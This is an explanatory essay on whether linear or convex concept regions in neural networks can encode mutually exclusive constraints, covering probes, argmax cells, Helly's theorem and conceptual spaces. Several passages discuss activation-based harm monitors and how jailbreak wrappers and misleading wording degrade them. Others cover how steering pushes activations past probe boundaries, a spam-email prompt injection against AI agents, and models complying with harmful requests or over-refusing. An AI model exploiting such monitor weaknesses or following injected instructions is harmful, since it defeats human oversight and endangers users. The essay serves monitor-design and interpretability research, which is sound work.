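# Can linear or convex concept representations in neural networks encode mutually exclusive constraints?

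## Concepts as regions of activation space, and three kinds of exclusion

A neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. The list that the network computes for one input at one layer is an *activation*. A list of d numbers is also a point in a space of d dimensions. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, look at where in this space the activations for human concepts lie, such as whether a text is in French, whether a statement is true, or whether a user wants something harmful. Very often they find, or assume, that a flat boundary separates activations with the concept from activations without it.

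Concepts also constrain one another. No whole number is both odd and even, and a chatbot should not comply with a harmful request. If concepts are regions in a space, a rule of this sort means that certain regions must have no point in common. Whether simple regions can satisfy such a rule depends on the kind of exclusion, the shape of the regions, and whether the rule must hold at every point of the space or only at the points the network produces.

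### Points, half-spaces and cells

A network with two-dimensional activations is enough to illustrate the vocabulary. Each activation is a pair x = (x₁, x₂), where x₁ grows with the harmfulness of the request and x₂ grows with the network's tendency to refuse it. A request for a bread recipe might produce (0, 0), and a request for help with a poisoning might produce (3, 3).

A *linear probe* is a classifier that detects a concept in an activation vector x using a direction w and a threshold b. It multiplies the matching coordinates of w and x, adds the products to get w·x, and classifies the concept as present when w·x > b. With w = (1, 0) and b = 1, a harmfulness probe selects every point to the right of the vertical line x₁ = 1. With w = (0, 1) and b = 1, a refusal probe selects every point above the horizontal line x₂ = 1. The set of activations that count as having a concept is its *concept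 region*. Both regions here are *half-spaces*, meaning all the points on one side of a flat boundary. The idea that a concept is a region is older than language models. *Contrastive Projection* (2026), a paper on reading the internals of language models, links it to Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, in which a category is a region in a space of interpretable qualities.

A region is *convex* if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Half-spaces are convex. For example, (2, 0) and (4, 6) both lie to the right of x₁ = 1, and so does every point between them. Discs and boxes are also convex, as is the overlap of any two convex regions. The region where activations encode either harmfulness or refusal, but not both, is not convex. It contains (3, 0) and (0, 3) but not their midpoint, (1.5, 1.5), which encodes both.

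With three or more rival concepts, a common method is to compute a linear score for each and pick the highest. The region where a concept's score is highest is its *argmax cell*. Let the scores be x₁ for A, x₂ for B and −x₁ − x₂ for C. At (3, 2) they are 3, 2 and −5, so the point lies in A's cell. Each cell is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces (A's is where x₁ > x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂ > 0). Unlike separate probes, the argmax rule guarantees exclusion. At (3, 2), separate probes with thresholds x₁ > 1 and x₂ > 1 would both fire. The argmax rule returns only A because it can pick only one winner, whatever the network has learned about A and B.

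The harmfulness–refusal plane is a slightly simplified picture of real measurements. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that activations at the last token (word or word-piece) of the user's instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, regardless of how the model responded. At the last token before the reply, activations clustered by whether the model refused. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) plotted prompts against both directions in the model Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary harmful prompts activated both directions, and benign prompts activated neither. The two directions are nearly perpendicular in late layers but much closer together around layer 12, so the right-angled axes above suit only part of the network.

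The plane is a simplification because the two readings come from different tokens, so each "point" joins two activations end to end. This doesn't change the geometry, since a half-space in either activation is still a half-space in the joined list. Using a single refusal axis is a more doubtful simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found them distinct. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals over missing capabilities or vague requests. If each kind had its own half-space, refusal in general would be the union of these half-spaces, which is usually not convex. Compliance, as the absence of every kind of refusal, would still be convex.

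### Stored linearly, read linearly

The *linear representation hypothesis* underlies all this. It is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions that one can read and change linearly. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, and count 5 papers using the phrase by the end of that year and 612 by December 2025.

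The hypothesis bundles together two claims, which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, pull apart. (They write "feature" for what a network stores about an input, which for present purposes is a concept with a numerical strength.) *Linear representation* is about storage. Each feature i has a vector aᵢ, and the activation is the sum of those vectors, each multiplied by the strength zᵢ of its feature:

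activation = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

*Linear accessibility* means that each feature can be read from the activation with a probe vector bᵢ, so that bᵢ · activation is within some small error ε of zᵢ for every input in a stated set.

Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference between linear storage and linear reading with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose a network stores cat along (1, 0) and happy along (1, 1). A text with cat strength 2 and happy strength 3 then has the activation 2(1, 0) + 3(1, 1) = (5, 3). The probes (1, −1) for cat and (0, 1) for happy recover the strengths exactly, as 5 − 3 = 2 and 3, even though the storage vectors are not perpendicular. This works because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's storage vector. When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*, it cannot have such a probe for every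 feature, and linear reading then requires more dimensions than linear storage does.

So a concept can have two different vectors, and the difference matters for *steering*, which means adding a vector to activations to make a concept more or less present in the output. Steering relies on the claim about storage. Adding the storage vector (1, 0) to (5, 3) raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves happy unchanged. Adding the cat *probe* (1, −1) gives (6, 2), which raises cat by 2 and lowers happy by 1. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the general point that steering vectors and probes respond differently to a change of coordinates. Doubling the first coordinate of every activation doubles a steering vector's first entry, but a probe's first entry must halve to give the same reading. The paper concludes that the hypothesis is a family of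 claims and that evidence for one need not support another.

Steering along a probe's direction also assumes that the concept's region is unbounded in that direction, as a half-space is. Once an activation enters the half-space, it stays there however far it is pushed in that direction, but a large enough push would move it out of a bounded region, even a convex one.

*Concept erasure* edits activations so that a chosen class of probes, usually linear ones, can no longer detect a concept. It therefore assumes that these probes use half-spaces. Such an edit mostly has to remove the difference between the average activation with the concept and the average without it, as *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) notes, citing earlier work. In the plane, setting only x₁ to zero moves the poisoning request from (3, 3) to (0, 3), and a probe on x₂ still separates it from the bread recipe.

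Lee and colleagues argue that there is no general answer to how far the hypothesis holds, and that it can only be tested for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. Their survey describes a small network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "my" stones from "yours" with 99% accuracy. The two labelings carry nearly the same information, but the players alternate, so a black stone is mine on one turn and yours on the next. The survey also lists features that no single direction captures, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. This arrangement is still compatible with convex regions. Seven scores pointing at seven spots on the circle give seven argmax cells, each a convex wedge, and no point inside one wedge belongs to another.

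Lee and colleagues also distinguish between a concept being readable from an activation and the rest of the network using it. A probe can't show whether the network uses the concept. Likewise, two regions may never overlap because the network enforces a rule, or only because an outside observer drew the boundaries well.

### Pairwise, joint and exactly-one

*Pairwise exclusion* means that no two of the listed concepts can apply at the same time. For example, a statement cannot be both true and false, though a line of nonsense may be neither. In the safety case, the two exclusive concepts are "the request is harmful" and "the model complies with it".

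*Joint exclusion* is weaker: the listed concepts cannot all hold together, though smaller groups of them can. Three friends with a two-seat car are in this position, since any two can ride. Software security has a real example. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned about AI agents, meaning language models with access to tools, that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned a broader version into a design rule. Within one session an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these properties:

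- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes the state of something or communicates externally

A spam email could contain hidden instructions to collect the contents of an inbox and forward them to the sender. The theft works only if the agent reads email from untrusted senders, has access to the inbox, and can write to unapproved recipients, so removing any one of these properties prevents it.

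Meta warns that designs can satisfy the rule and still fail. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but urged great caution about anything that lets untrusted input trigger a change of state, which is the pair A and C. Ruling out that pair altogether would replace the joint exclusion with a pairwise one, which has a different geometry. The rule also governs how engineers configure an agent. It would bear on activations only if a network represented the three properties internally, or if a monitor tried to read them there.

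An *exactly-one constraint* requires that one, and only one, of the listed concepts hold. For example, today is exactly one day of the week. In ordinary two-valued logic, a meaningful statement is exactly one of true and false, so it cannot be both or neither. The safety example is the rule that a model should refuse a request if and only if it is harmful, which means that exactly one of "harmful" and "complies" should hold. Complying with a harmful request breaks this rule, and so does refusing a harmless one, which is usually called over-refusal. A pairwise exclusion would forbid only the first.

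Listing the possible combinations of concepts shows how the kinds of exclusion differ. Three concepts, A, B and C, have eight combinations. We can write each as three digits, with 1 for a concept that holds and 0 for one that does not, so 110 means A and B without C.

| Combinations of A, B, C | Pairwise exclusion | Joint exclusion | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
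| 100, 010, 001 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 110, 101, 011 | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| 111 | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

A *minimal forbidden set* is a group of concepts that cannot all hold at once, although every smaller group drawn from it can. Joint exclusion has one such set, {A, B, C}. Pairwise exclusion has three: {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. Pairwise exclusion also forbids {A, B, C}, but that set is not minimal because each pair in it is already forbidden. Minimal forbidden sets capture every restriction on which concepts can hold together, but they cannot capture the ban on 000 in the last column, which requires the regions together to cover the space.

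Curto, Gross and colleagues (2015) studied such lists in *What makes a neural code convex?* They started from neurons in the rat hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular, roughly convex patch of its surroundings. Each location has a pattern of 0s and 1s showing which patches contain it, and the list of patterns that occur is called a "code". They asked which codes can arise from convex regions. If we treat activations as locations and concept regions as patches, this becomes the question of which exclusions convex concepts can represent. By convention their codes always include the all-zero pattern, so an exactly-one constraint, which rules out that pattern, needs separate treatment.

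### Everywhere, or only on the data

*Exclusion everywhere* means that no point of activation space lies in all the regions that the rule keeps apart. *Exclusion on the data* is weaker, because the regions may overlap as long as the model produces no activation in the overlap.

In the harmfulness–refusal plane, the harmful region is x₁ > 1. If every reply short of a refusal counts as compliance, the compliant region is x₂ ≤ 1. These regions overlap in the lower right corner, which includes the point (3, 0). Moving the thresholds only moves the corner, because two half-spaces always meet unless their boundaries are parallel. Parallel boundaries would require measuring harmfulness and refusal along the same axis, which would no longer distinguish them. But if the model produces activations only near (0, 0) and (3, 3), none fall in the corner and the exclusion holds on the data.

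Real models sometimes accept harmful requests, so the forbidden corner is not empty. Zhao and colleagues collected all four kinds of case: refused harmful requests, accepted harmless ones, refused harmless ones and accepted harmful ones. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) reports that fifteen models refused between 198 and 340 of 410 harmful prompts, which leaves at least 70 that each model answered, and between 23 and 123 of 638 harmless ones. These counts come from searching replies for stock refusal phrases, which misses many replies that withhold harmful help. In a separate audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that the search had classed as answers, only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the others hedged, offered a cleaned-up version or refused in different words. The number of cases in the forbidden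 corner therefore depends heavily on what counts as complying.

The gap between the two standards matters most for a monitor, a classifier that reads activations while a model is in use and raises an alarm, because its builders train it on examples they have and then use it on inputs they did not anticipate. Mishra and colleagues tested harm monitors on both kinds of input. They measured the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On prompts like those in training, every monitor that read activations scored at least 0.998. They then tested requests with misleading wording. Harmful requests were put in slang, a persuasive justification or a jailbreak wrapper, and harmless ones included a violent-sounding word or two. Latent Guard, a published monitor that compares an activation with the average harmful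 and the average harmless one, fell to a median of 0.62 when reading the end of the instruction. A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class scored 0.81. The experiment tests where one region's boundary falls, not whether two regions overlap, but an exclusion checked only on familiar data depends on the same kind of boundary.

A probe can also classify its training data perfectly and get other data backwards. For example, a harmfulness probe might be trained only on requests without fictional framing. On those requests, "harmful" and "harmful or fictional, but not both" always have the same value, so the training data can't show which one the probe learned. On fictional requests they have opposite values, so a probe that learned the second would pass harmful stories and flag harmless ones. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a toy network, credits this argument to Marks.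 In that network, a probe could represent either concept, but the second needed much larger weights. Standard training penalises large weights, so a probe would probably learn the intended concept. This tendency was found in a toy model, so it gives little assurance about a deployed monitor.

Steering can also produce activations that do not occur on the data. It may move an activation into a region where two concepts overlap, even if no prompt has ever reached that region, so concepts that exclude each other on the data may not do so after steering.

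There are three competing views on whether convex regions can encode exclusion. The first is that they are enough. *Every Binary Code Can Be Realized by Convex Sets* (2017) proves that any list of allowed combinations fits some arrangement of convex regions in a space with enough dimensions. The second is that convexity limits which exclusions fit. Helly's theorem, in the form given by *Bounding Helly numbers via Betti numbers* (2013), implies that convex regions in d dimensions cannot have a minimal forbidden set of more than d + 1 concepts, where a minimal forbidden set is a group of concepts that cannot all apply at once, though any smaller group of them can. The third is that exclusion needs a nonlinear readout, because a violation such as "harmful or refused, but not both" does not fill a half-space even when harmfulness and refusal each do.

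## The view that convex regions are enough

The idea that concepts are convex regions comes from the study of human thought. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that people represent things as points in a *conceptual space*, whose axes are qualities such as temperature, weight, pitch or brightness. Things seem more similar the closer their points are. A concept is a region of this space. *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (Gärdenfors, 2004) adds that a natural concept, the kind that most simple words express, is a convex region, so if English speakers call two shades red, they should also call every shade between them red.

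His best evidence concerns perception. Languages divide the colour circle in different places, but apparently always into convex pieces. Two frequencies in a vowel's sound are enough to identify it fairly accurately, and in a 1961 study of American speech, the examples of each vowel formed a convex region in the plane of those frequencies. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it, does not form a convex region in any ordinary colour space. Convexity would also help a learner, who could generalise from two examples to everything between them. Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016) add in *Spaces in the Brain* that it helps people communicate.

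Convexity alone does not make concepts mutually exclusive, since the regions for scarlet and red could both be convex and still overlap. Prototypes provide the exclusion. People judge some members of a category to be more typical than others (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin), so suppose that each concept has a most typical point, its *prototype*, and that each thing belongs to the concept with the nearest prototype. This rule divides the space into one cell per prototype, a pattern called a Voronoi tessellation. The cells do not overlap except at their boundaries, where a point is equally near to two or more prototypes.

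With ordinary straight-line distance, the cells are also convex. A point x is nearer to prototype p than to prototype q when |x − p|² < |x − q|². Both sides contain |x|², which cancels and leaves

2(p − q)·x > |p|² − |q|²

This inequality has the form w·x > b, so it describes a half-space. The cell of p is the set of points that satisfy the inequality for every rival q, so it is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex. Gärdenfors reports that Petitot used such cells in 1989 to model the boundaries between the consonants b, d, g, p, t and k. These six mutually exclusive categories fit in a plane with one axis for voicing and one for where in the mouth the sound forms.

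### From prototypes to softmax

The last layer of a typical classifier works in nearly the same way. It computes a linear score for each class, and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A language model does this for every token it might produce next. Since exponentials preserve order, the class with the highest score also has the highest probability, so the regions where each class is most probable are argmax cells.

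*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard proof that these cells are convex. The scores are linear, so the difference between two classes' scores changes at a constant rate along a line segment. A class that scores highest at both ends therefore scores highest everywhere between them.

The nearest-prototype rule is a special case, in which the score for prototype p is p·x − |p|²/2. Gärdenfors and Williams (2001), in *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces*, describe a more general version that allows for concepts of different sizes. It gives each prototype a radius r and compares the "power distance" |x − p|² − r² instead of |x − p|². The |x|² terms still cancel, so the boundaries stay flat. A larger radius only adds a constant to the concept's score, as a bias term does in the last layer of a network.

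A softmax output gives pairwise exclusion by construction, even in a network with random weights. This exclusion holds for all activations, including those that no input produces and only steering could reach. The softmax probabilities are graded, and several classes can have sizeable probabilities at once, but at most one can exceed a half.

Pairwise exclusion also doesn't need many dimensions. Helly's theorem limits the size of minimal forbidden sets, but under pairwise exclusion every such set is a pair, which the theorem allows even in one dimension. For example, prototypes at 1, 2, 3 and so on divide a line into as many intervals as needed.

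### The cost in margin

Squeezing many classes into few dimensions reduces the *margin*, the amount by which the right class's score exceeds its nearest rival's. To calculate the margin, we can give each of n classes a direction wᵢ of length 1, let its score at activation x be wᵢ·x, and let its typical activation be wᵢ. At that activation, class i scores 1 and each rival scores the cosine of the angle between its direction and wᵢ.

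If the directions are evenly spaced around a circle, the nearest rival is at an angle of 2π/n, so the gap in score is

1 − cos(2π/n)

For large n the gap is about 20/n², so doubling the number of classes divides it by four. The days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, would have a gap of 0.38 under this idealised rule.

The roomiest arrangement is a *simplex*, a generalised triangle with n corners in n − 1 dimensions. The directions to its corners add up to zero, and every pair of them has the same cosine c. Multiplying the sum by any one direction gives 1 + (n − 1)c = 0, so c = −1/(n − 1), and the gap is

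1 + 1/(n − 1) = n/(n − 1)

No other arrangement of n directions has a larger minimum angle between pairs. The squared length of the sum of n unit vectors cannot be negative, so the average cosine between pairs is at least −1/(n − 1).

An activation must move by the square root of half the score gap before it crosses into a rival's cell.

| Classes | Circle: score gap | Circle: distance to boundary | Simplex: dimensions | Simplex: score gap | Simplex: distance to boundary |
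|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 9 | 1.11 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 99 | 1.01 | 0.71 |

With 100 classes on a circle, softmax gives the right class a probability of 2.147% and each of its neighbours 2.143%. To make the right class ten times as probable as its neighbours, the activation would have to be about 1,170 times as long. With the classes at the vertices of a simplex, it would have to be only 2.3 times as long. Lengthening the activation doesn't help if its noise grows at the same rate.

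Exclusion is as strict with 100 classes as with three, because the cells never overlap. But accuracy is lower with 100, because a small disturbance can move an activation into a neighbouring cell, where the readout still returns one class, but the wrong one.

Placing one class at each end of every axis gives most of the benefit of a simplex with about half the dimensions, since d dimensions hold 2d classes. Any two directions are then either perpendicular or opposite, which makes the gap exactly 1. A hundred classes need only 50 dimensions, compared with a simplex that has a gap of 1.01 but needs about twice as many. Researchers have reported simplices in language models, but these may or may not encode exclusion.

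### Whether concepts have to be convex

All this shows that convex regions can exclude one another, but not that concepts in people or networks are convex. Hernández-Conde (2017) argues in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that none of Gärdenfors's reasons compels us to think they are.

One of his arguments is that prototypes require less than convexity. If an object belongs to a concept, then anything between that object and the prototype should belong too, since it resembles the prototype even more. This makes the region *star-shaped*, which means it contains the segment from each of its points to the prototype, but not necessarily the segment between any two of its points. A five-pointed star with its prototype in the middle is star-shaped but not convex.

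Hernández-Conde also points out that the proof that nearest-prototype cells are convex relies on straight-line distance. "City-block" distance, which adds up the differences along each axis, can give cells with bent boundaries. He cites a 1972 experiment in which the measure that best fitted people's judgements had an exponent of 1.7, where 1 is city-block and 2 is straight-line. Even a small departure from 2 can produce cells that are not convex.

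His third argument allows straight-line distance but gives the concepts different weights. Someone who has seen hundreds of dogs and very few foxes might be more likely to call an unfamiliar animal a dog. He suggests multiplying the distance to each prototype by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples seen. For a person who has seen one fox and a great many dogs, this doubles the distance to the fox prototype and barely changes the distance to the dog prototype. If the dog prototype is at (0, 0) and the fox prototype is at (3, 0), the fox region is a disc of radius 2 around (4, 0), and the dog region is everything outside it. The points (4, 3) and (4, −3) count as dogs, but the point halfway between them counts as a fox, so the dog region is not convex.

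Gärdenfors replies that he never claimed convexity was necessary. In *Convexity Is an Empirical Law in the Theory of Conceptual Spaces* (2019), he calls it an empirically testable law and says that the many ways it could be false show how much it predicts. A draft of the reply, *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, discusses particular cases, such as swans, which are black or white but not grey. This looks like a gap in the middle of the concept. Gärdenfors answers that colour is not part of what makes something a swan, and that people would accept a yellow bird as a swan if it were like one in every other way. He also denies that his theory depends on prototypes, because "long" and "heavy" pick out convex regions even though length and weight have no prototypes.

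This answers the charge that convexity is unproven, but the evidence comes mainly from perception, and colours and vowels tell us little about a concept like "harmful request". If a theorist may drop any quality on which a concept turns out not to be convex, as in the answer about swans, the law also becomes much harder to refute. Some researchers who use the framework have given up the convexity requirement. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2018) uses star-shaped sets with fuzzy edges instead.

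This dispute matters less for exclusion. The dog and fox regions are still disjoint, because a nearest-prototype rule assigns each point to one concept whatever the distance measure or the weights. The objections also don't affect a network's last layer, where the scores are linear and the cells must be convex. Whether regions in the earlier layers are convex is an empirical question, as Gärdenfors would say.

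### Convexity inside trained networks

Tětková and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark studied this question in five networks that had first learned from unlabelled data (*pretraining*). They measured the regions for each class before and after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a labelled task. To get class labels from a pretrained network, they froze it and trained a single linear layer on top.

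| Data | Network | Classes | Accuracy, frozen → fine-tuned | Graph score with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | data2vec | 1,000 | 47% → 84% | 0.1% |
| Wrist movements | a ResNet | 4 | 72% → 77% | 25% |
| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 64% → 99.9% | 9% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 | 60% → 69% | 5% |
| Blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 | 85% → 94% | 12–13% |

They measured convexity in two ways. For the *Euclidean* score, they took two activations from the same layer that the network assigned to the same class, and picked ten evenly spaced points on the line segment between them. They fed each point through the remaining layers and counted how many the network assigned to that class.

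The *graph* score allows for activations that lie on a curved surface, which a straight segment would leave. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path along these links between two members of a class. The score is the share of intermediate activations on the path that belong to the class. A pair with a direct link scores 1, and a pair with no path scores 0. Random labels give a graph score of roughly one divided by the number of classes, as the last column of the table shows.

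Both scores were well above these chance levels in all five networks, and fine-tuning generally raised them. In the pretrained network for wrist movements, the Euclidean score rose from about 80% in the first layer measured to 100% in the last. In the blood-cell network, the graph score rose from 78.4% after pretraining to 98.9% after fine-tuning. The softmax proof already guarantees the Euclidean score of 100% in the last layer. The graph score can be lower even there, because a class may consist of separate clusters, with the shortest path between them running through another class. Tětková and colleagues suspect that this happened with newsgroups on closely related topics.

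The team also found that the network tended to recognise classes better after fine-tuning if their regions were more convex beforehand. Jensen (2025), in *Peeking inside AI brains*, the university's article on the *Nature Communications* version, quotes the project's leader, Lars Kai Hansen, saying that convexity might be a useful indicator of what a model can learn. It would be a rough indicator, because the correlations are weak. In the 2023 preprint they were 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity. The journal article's *Supplementary Materials* (2025) give 0.265 for graph convexity across the thousand classes of photographs, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in accuracy.

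None of these scores measures exclusion. The network gives each activation one label, so the regions in the study are disjoint at every layer, whatever their convexity scores. Convex regions defined in other ways can overlap, as the half-spaces for "harmful" and "compliant" do.

If regions are mutually exclusive at a network's output, the corresponding regions in earlier layers are too, but convexity may not be preserved in this way. Two activations in an early layer that lead to different winning classes must be different activations, so disjoint output regions imply disjoint regions in every layer back to the input. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey of networks built from piecewise-linear units, explains that the inputs belonging to one class form a union of flat-sided convex pieces, and that these pieces can be disconnected in a network with only two layers.

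Convexity makes the exclusion simple to read. A flat boundary can always separate two disjoint convex regions, so if the regions for two classes were exactly convex in some middle layer, a linear probe there could tell the classes apart without the rest of the network. A score of 80% doesn't guarantee this. The graph score uses only activations that real inputs produced, so it describes the regions only where there is data. The Euclidean score also tests points between those activations, which the network may never produce, but it doesn't test points beyond them, where strong steering could push activations.

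### One winner every time

The argmax rule always selects one class, so it encodes an exactly-one constraint rather than pairwise exclusion, which is too strict for some purposes. For example, a classifier with classes for French, English and German must assign a page of random digits to one of them. The usual remedy is to add a "none" class. If "none" has a constant score of 0.5, it is selected wherever every language scores below 0.5. That region is convex, and the classifier now encodes pairwise exclusion because it allows either one language or no language.

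The remedy reduces the margin. At a typical French activation, French scores 1 and "none" scores 0.5, so the margin is at most 0.5 however well the languages are spread out. The remedy also provides only one cell for everything that isn't a language. If two kinds of non-language lie on opposite sides of the French region, no single convex cell can contain both without including part of that region, so each kind needs its own class.

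Borderline cases are also awkward. Two nearly identical activations on opposite sides of a boundary get different labels, although many human concepts shade into one another. Douven, Decock and colleagues (2011) observe in *Vagueness* that modeling such vagueness in conceptual spaces is far from straightforward.

Concepts that can hold together need separate groups of scores. A text can be both French and a question, but if "French" and "question" shared one argmax, the readout would return only the higher-scoring one. With one group for languages and another for sentence types, each group has its own argmax, and the region for French questions is the intersection of two convex cells, which is also convex. But someone has to choose which concepts belong in each group, and that choice imposes the exclusion. A single argmax would separate "French" from "question" as strictly as it separates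 "French" from "German", so its failure to return two concepts together is not evidence that the network represents them as incompatible.

Joint exclusion fits this scheme less well. Meta's rule for AI agents allows any two of three risky properties but not all three, so an argmax over the properties, which picks only one, would forbid too much. One can instead assign a class to each allowed combination. This takes seven classes (2³ − 1) for three properties, and 1,023 (2¹⁰ − 1) for ten properties of which any nine may hold together. Each combination has a convex region, but the region for a single property is a union of several of these, and a union of convex regions need not be convex.

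Building exclusion into a safety monitor can be harmful. Suppose the monitor uses a single argmax to choose between "the request is harmful" and "the model complies." It can never report both, so its output always satisfies the exclusion rule. When the model does comply with a harmful request, the monitor reports only the higher-scoring concept and so misses the violation it was built to catch. To detect violations, it has to read harm and compliance separately, and separate half-spaces generally overlap.

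## The view that convexity limits which exclusions fit

A monitor with separate probes can catch a violation because the probes' regions overlap, but this overlap also means that the probes do not encode the rule against it. Whether separate half-spaces or other convex regions can avoid overlapping depends on the number of concepts in the rule and the number of dimensions the regions have.

### Separate linear probes

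Two probes, w₁·x > b₁ and w₂·x > b₂, where w₁ and w₂ have length 1, define half-spaces that can be disjoint only if w₂ = −w₁. Otherwise, moving any activation by w₁ + w₂ raises both w₁·x and w₂·x by 1 + w₁·w₂, which is positive, so enough such steps bring both above their thresholds. When w₂ = −w₁, the second condition becomes w₁·x < −b₂, and the half-spaces are disjoint if b₁ + b₂ ≥ 0.

Three half-spaces can therefore never be pairwise disjoint. The second and third would both have to point in the opposite direction from the first, so they would point the same way and overlap. Separate linear probes can keep "true" and "false" apart everywhere, but they can't do the same for French, English and German, however many dimensions the network has. Argmax cells avoid this limit because each one is an intersection of several half-spaces.

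Trained probes are unlikely to point in exactly opposite directions, but nearly opposite probes may still exclude each other in practice. If both thresholds equal a positive number b and the angle between the directions is θ, the overlap begins at a distance of b/cos(θ/2) from the origin. This distance is 1.4b for perpendicular directions and 115b for directions 179° apart. A network may never produce activations as far out as 115b, and steering of ordinary strength would not reach that distance. If no activation is longer than R, even two perpendicular probes never fire together when both thresholds are above 0.71R.

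For larger groups there is a general test. The half-spaces wᵢ·x > bᵢ have no common point exactly when some weights λᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero, satisfy

Σ λᵢwᵢ = 0 and Σ λᵢbᵢ ≥ 0

One half of this follows by addition. If x lay in all the half-spaces, we could multiply each inequality by its weight and add them up. The left side of the sum would then have to be strictly larger than the right, but the left side is 0 and the right side is at least 0.

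The other half, that such weights exist whenever the half-spaces have no common point, is one of the results known as theorems of the alternative. Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, credits the version with all thresholds at zero to Gordan in 1873, and derives such results from the fact that a flat boundary can separate two disjoint convex sets. Here, each activation x gives a list of the amounts wᵢ·x − bᵢ by which it exceeds each threshold, and as x varies, these lists form a flat surface. If the half-spaces have no common point, the surface does not meet the region where every entry is positive, so a flat boundary separates the two. The coefficients of that boundary are the weights. Ball (2023), in *A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities*, proves a version with 60 special cases by algebra alone, eliminating one variable at a time.

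A researcher can use standard linear programming to test whether a given set of probes could ever all fire at once. The method finds the weights efficiently, and anyone can then check them by addition.

Most sets of probes exclude no combination of concepts, because their directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. For any set of readings from such probes, some activation produces it. For example, twenty separately trained probes in the 4,096-dimensional activations of Llama-3.1-8B will almost certainly be linearly independent. All 1,048,576 combinations of their yes-or-no outputs then occur somewhere in the space, including any that never appeared in the training data.

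Exclusion therefore needs directions that cancel. The simplest case after a pair of opposites is three directions in a plane, 120° apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If each probe has a threshold of 0.2, all three can never fire together, because their directions add up to zero and so do their readings of any activation. In the test, the weights are all 1 and the thresholds sum to 0.6. Any two probes can still fire together, as they do at (0.5, 0.87), where the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The probes therefore encode joint exclusion, which is the form of Meta's rule for AI agents.

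The same probes can also satisfy pairwise exclusion on the data. Suppose the network produces activations only near the three points w₁, w₂ and w₃. At each point, one probe outputs 1 and the other two output −0.5, so only one fires. Steering can break this pattern, since adding w₂ to the activation w₁ gives (0.5, 0.87), where the first two probes both fire.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the general condition for this kind of success. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as sums of many learned features, few of which are active at once. Each neuron detects a feature with a direction and a threshold, as a linear probe does. The paper proves that one neuron per concept can separate all the concepts if and only if, for each concept, the convex hull of its activations (the smallest convex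 region containing them) does not meet the convex hull of all the other activations. The three clusters above meet this condition. Adding a fourth cluster at the origin would violate it, because that cluster would lie inside the triangle formed by the other three and no half-space could pick it out alone.

There is a useful middle ground between the whole space and the data. Many networks contain units that output zero in place of any negative number, so the activations of those units have no negative coordinates. Itskov, Kunin and Rosen (2018), in *Hyperplane Neural Codes and the Polar Complex*, study half-spaces cut down to a convex domain of this sort, which describe the outputs of a one-layer network. The restriction makes exclusion much easier. Consider three probes:

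x₁ > x₂ + x₃, x₂ > x₁ + x₃, x₃ > x₁ + x₂

Adding the first two inequalities gives 0 > 2x₃, which is impossible if no coordinate is negative. The same holds for the other pairs, so these three half-spaces are pairwise disjoint within the domain.

According to *What can topology tell us about the neural code?* (2016), such half-spaces produce fewer patterns than convex regions in general, but they can realize the same choices of which groups overlap. For n concepts, one construction uses a nonnegative coordinate for each maximal group that may hold together. A concept's score is the sum of the coordinates for groups that contain it, minus n times the sum of the rest, and the concept holds when its score is positive. Every allowed group lacks at least one member of any forbidden group. Adding up the scores of a forbidden group's members therefore subtracts each coordinate at least n times and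 adds it at most n − 1 times. The total cannot be positive, so the scores cannot all be positive.

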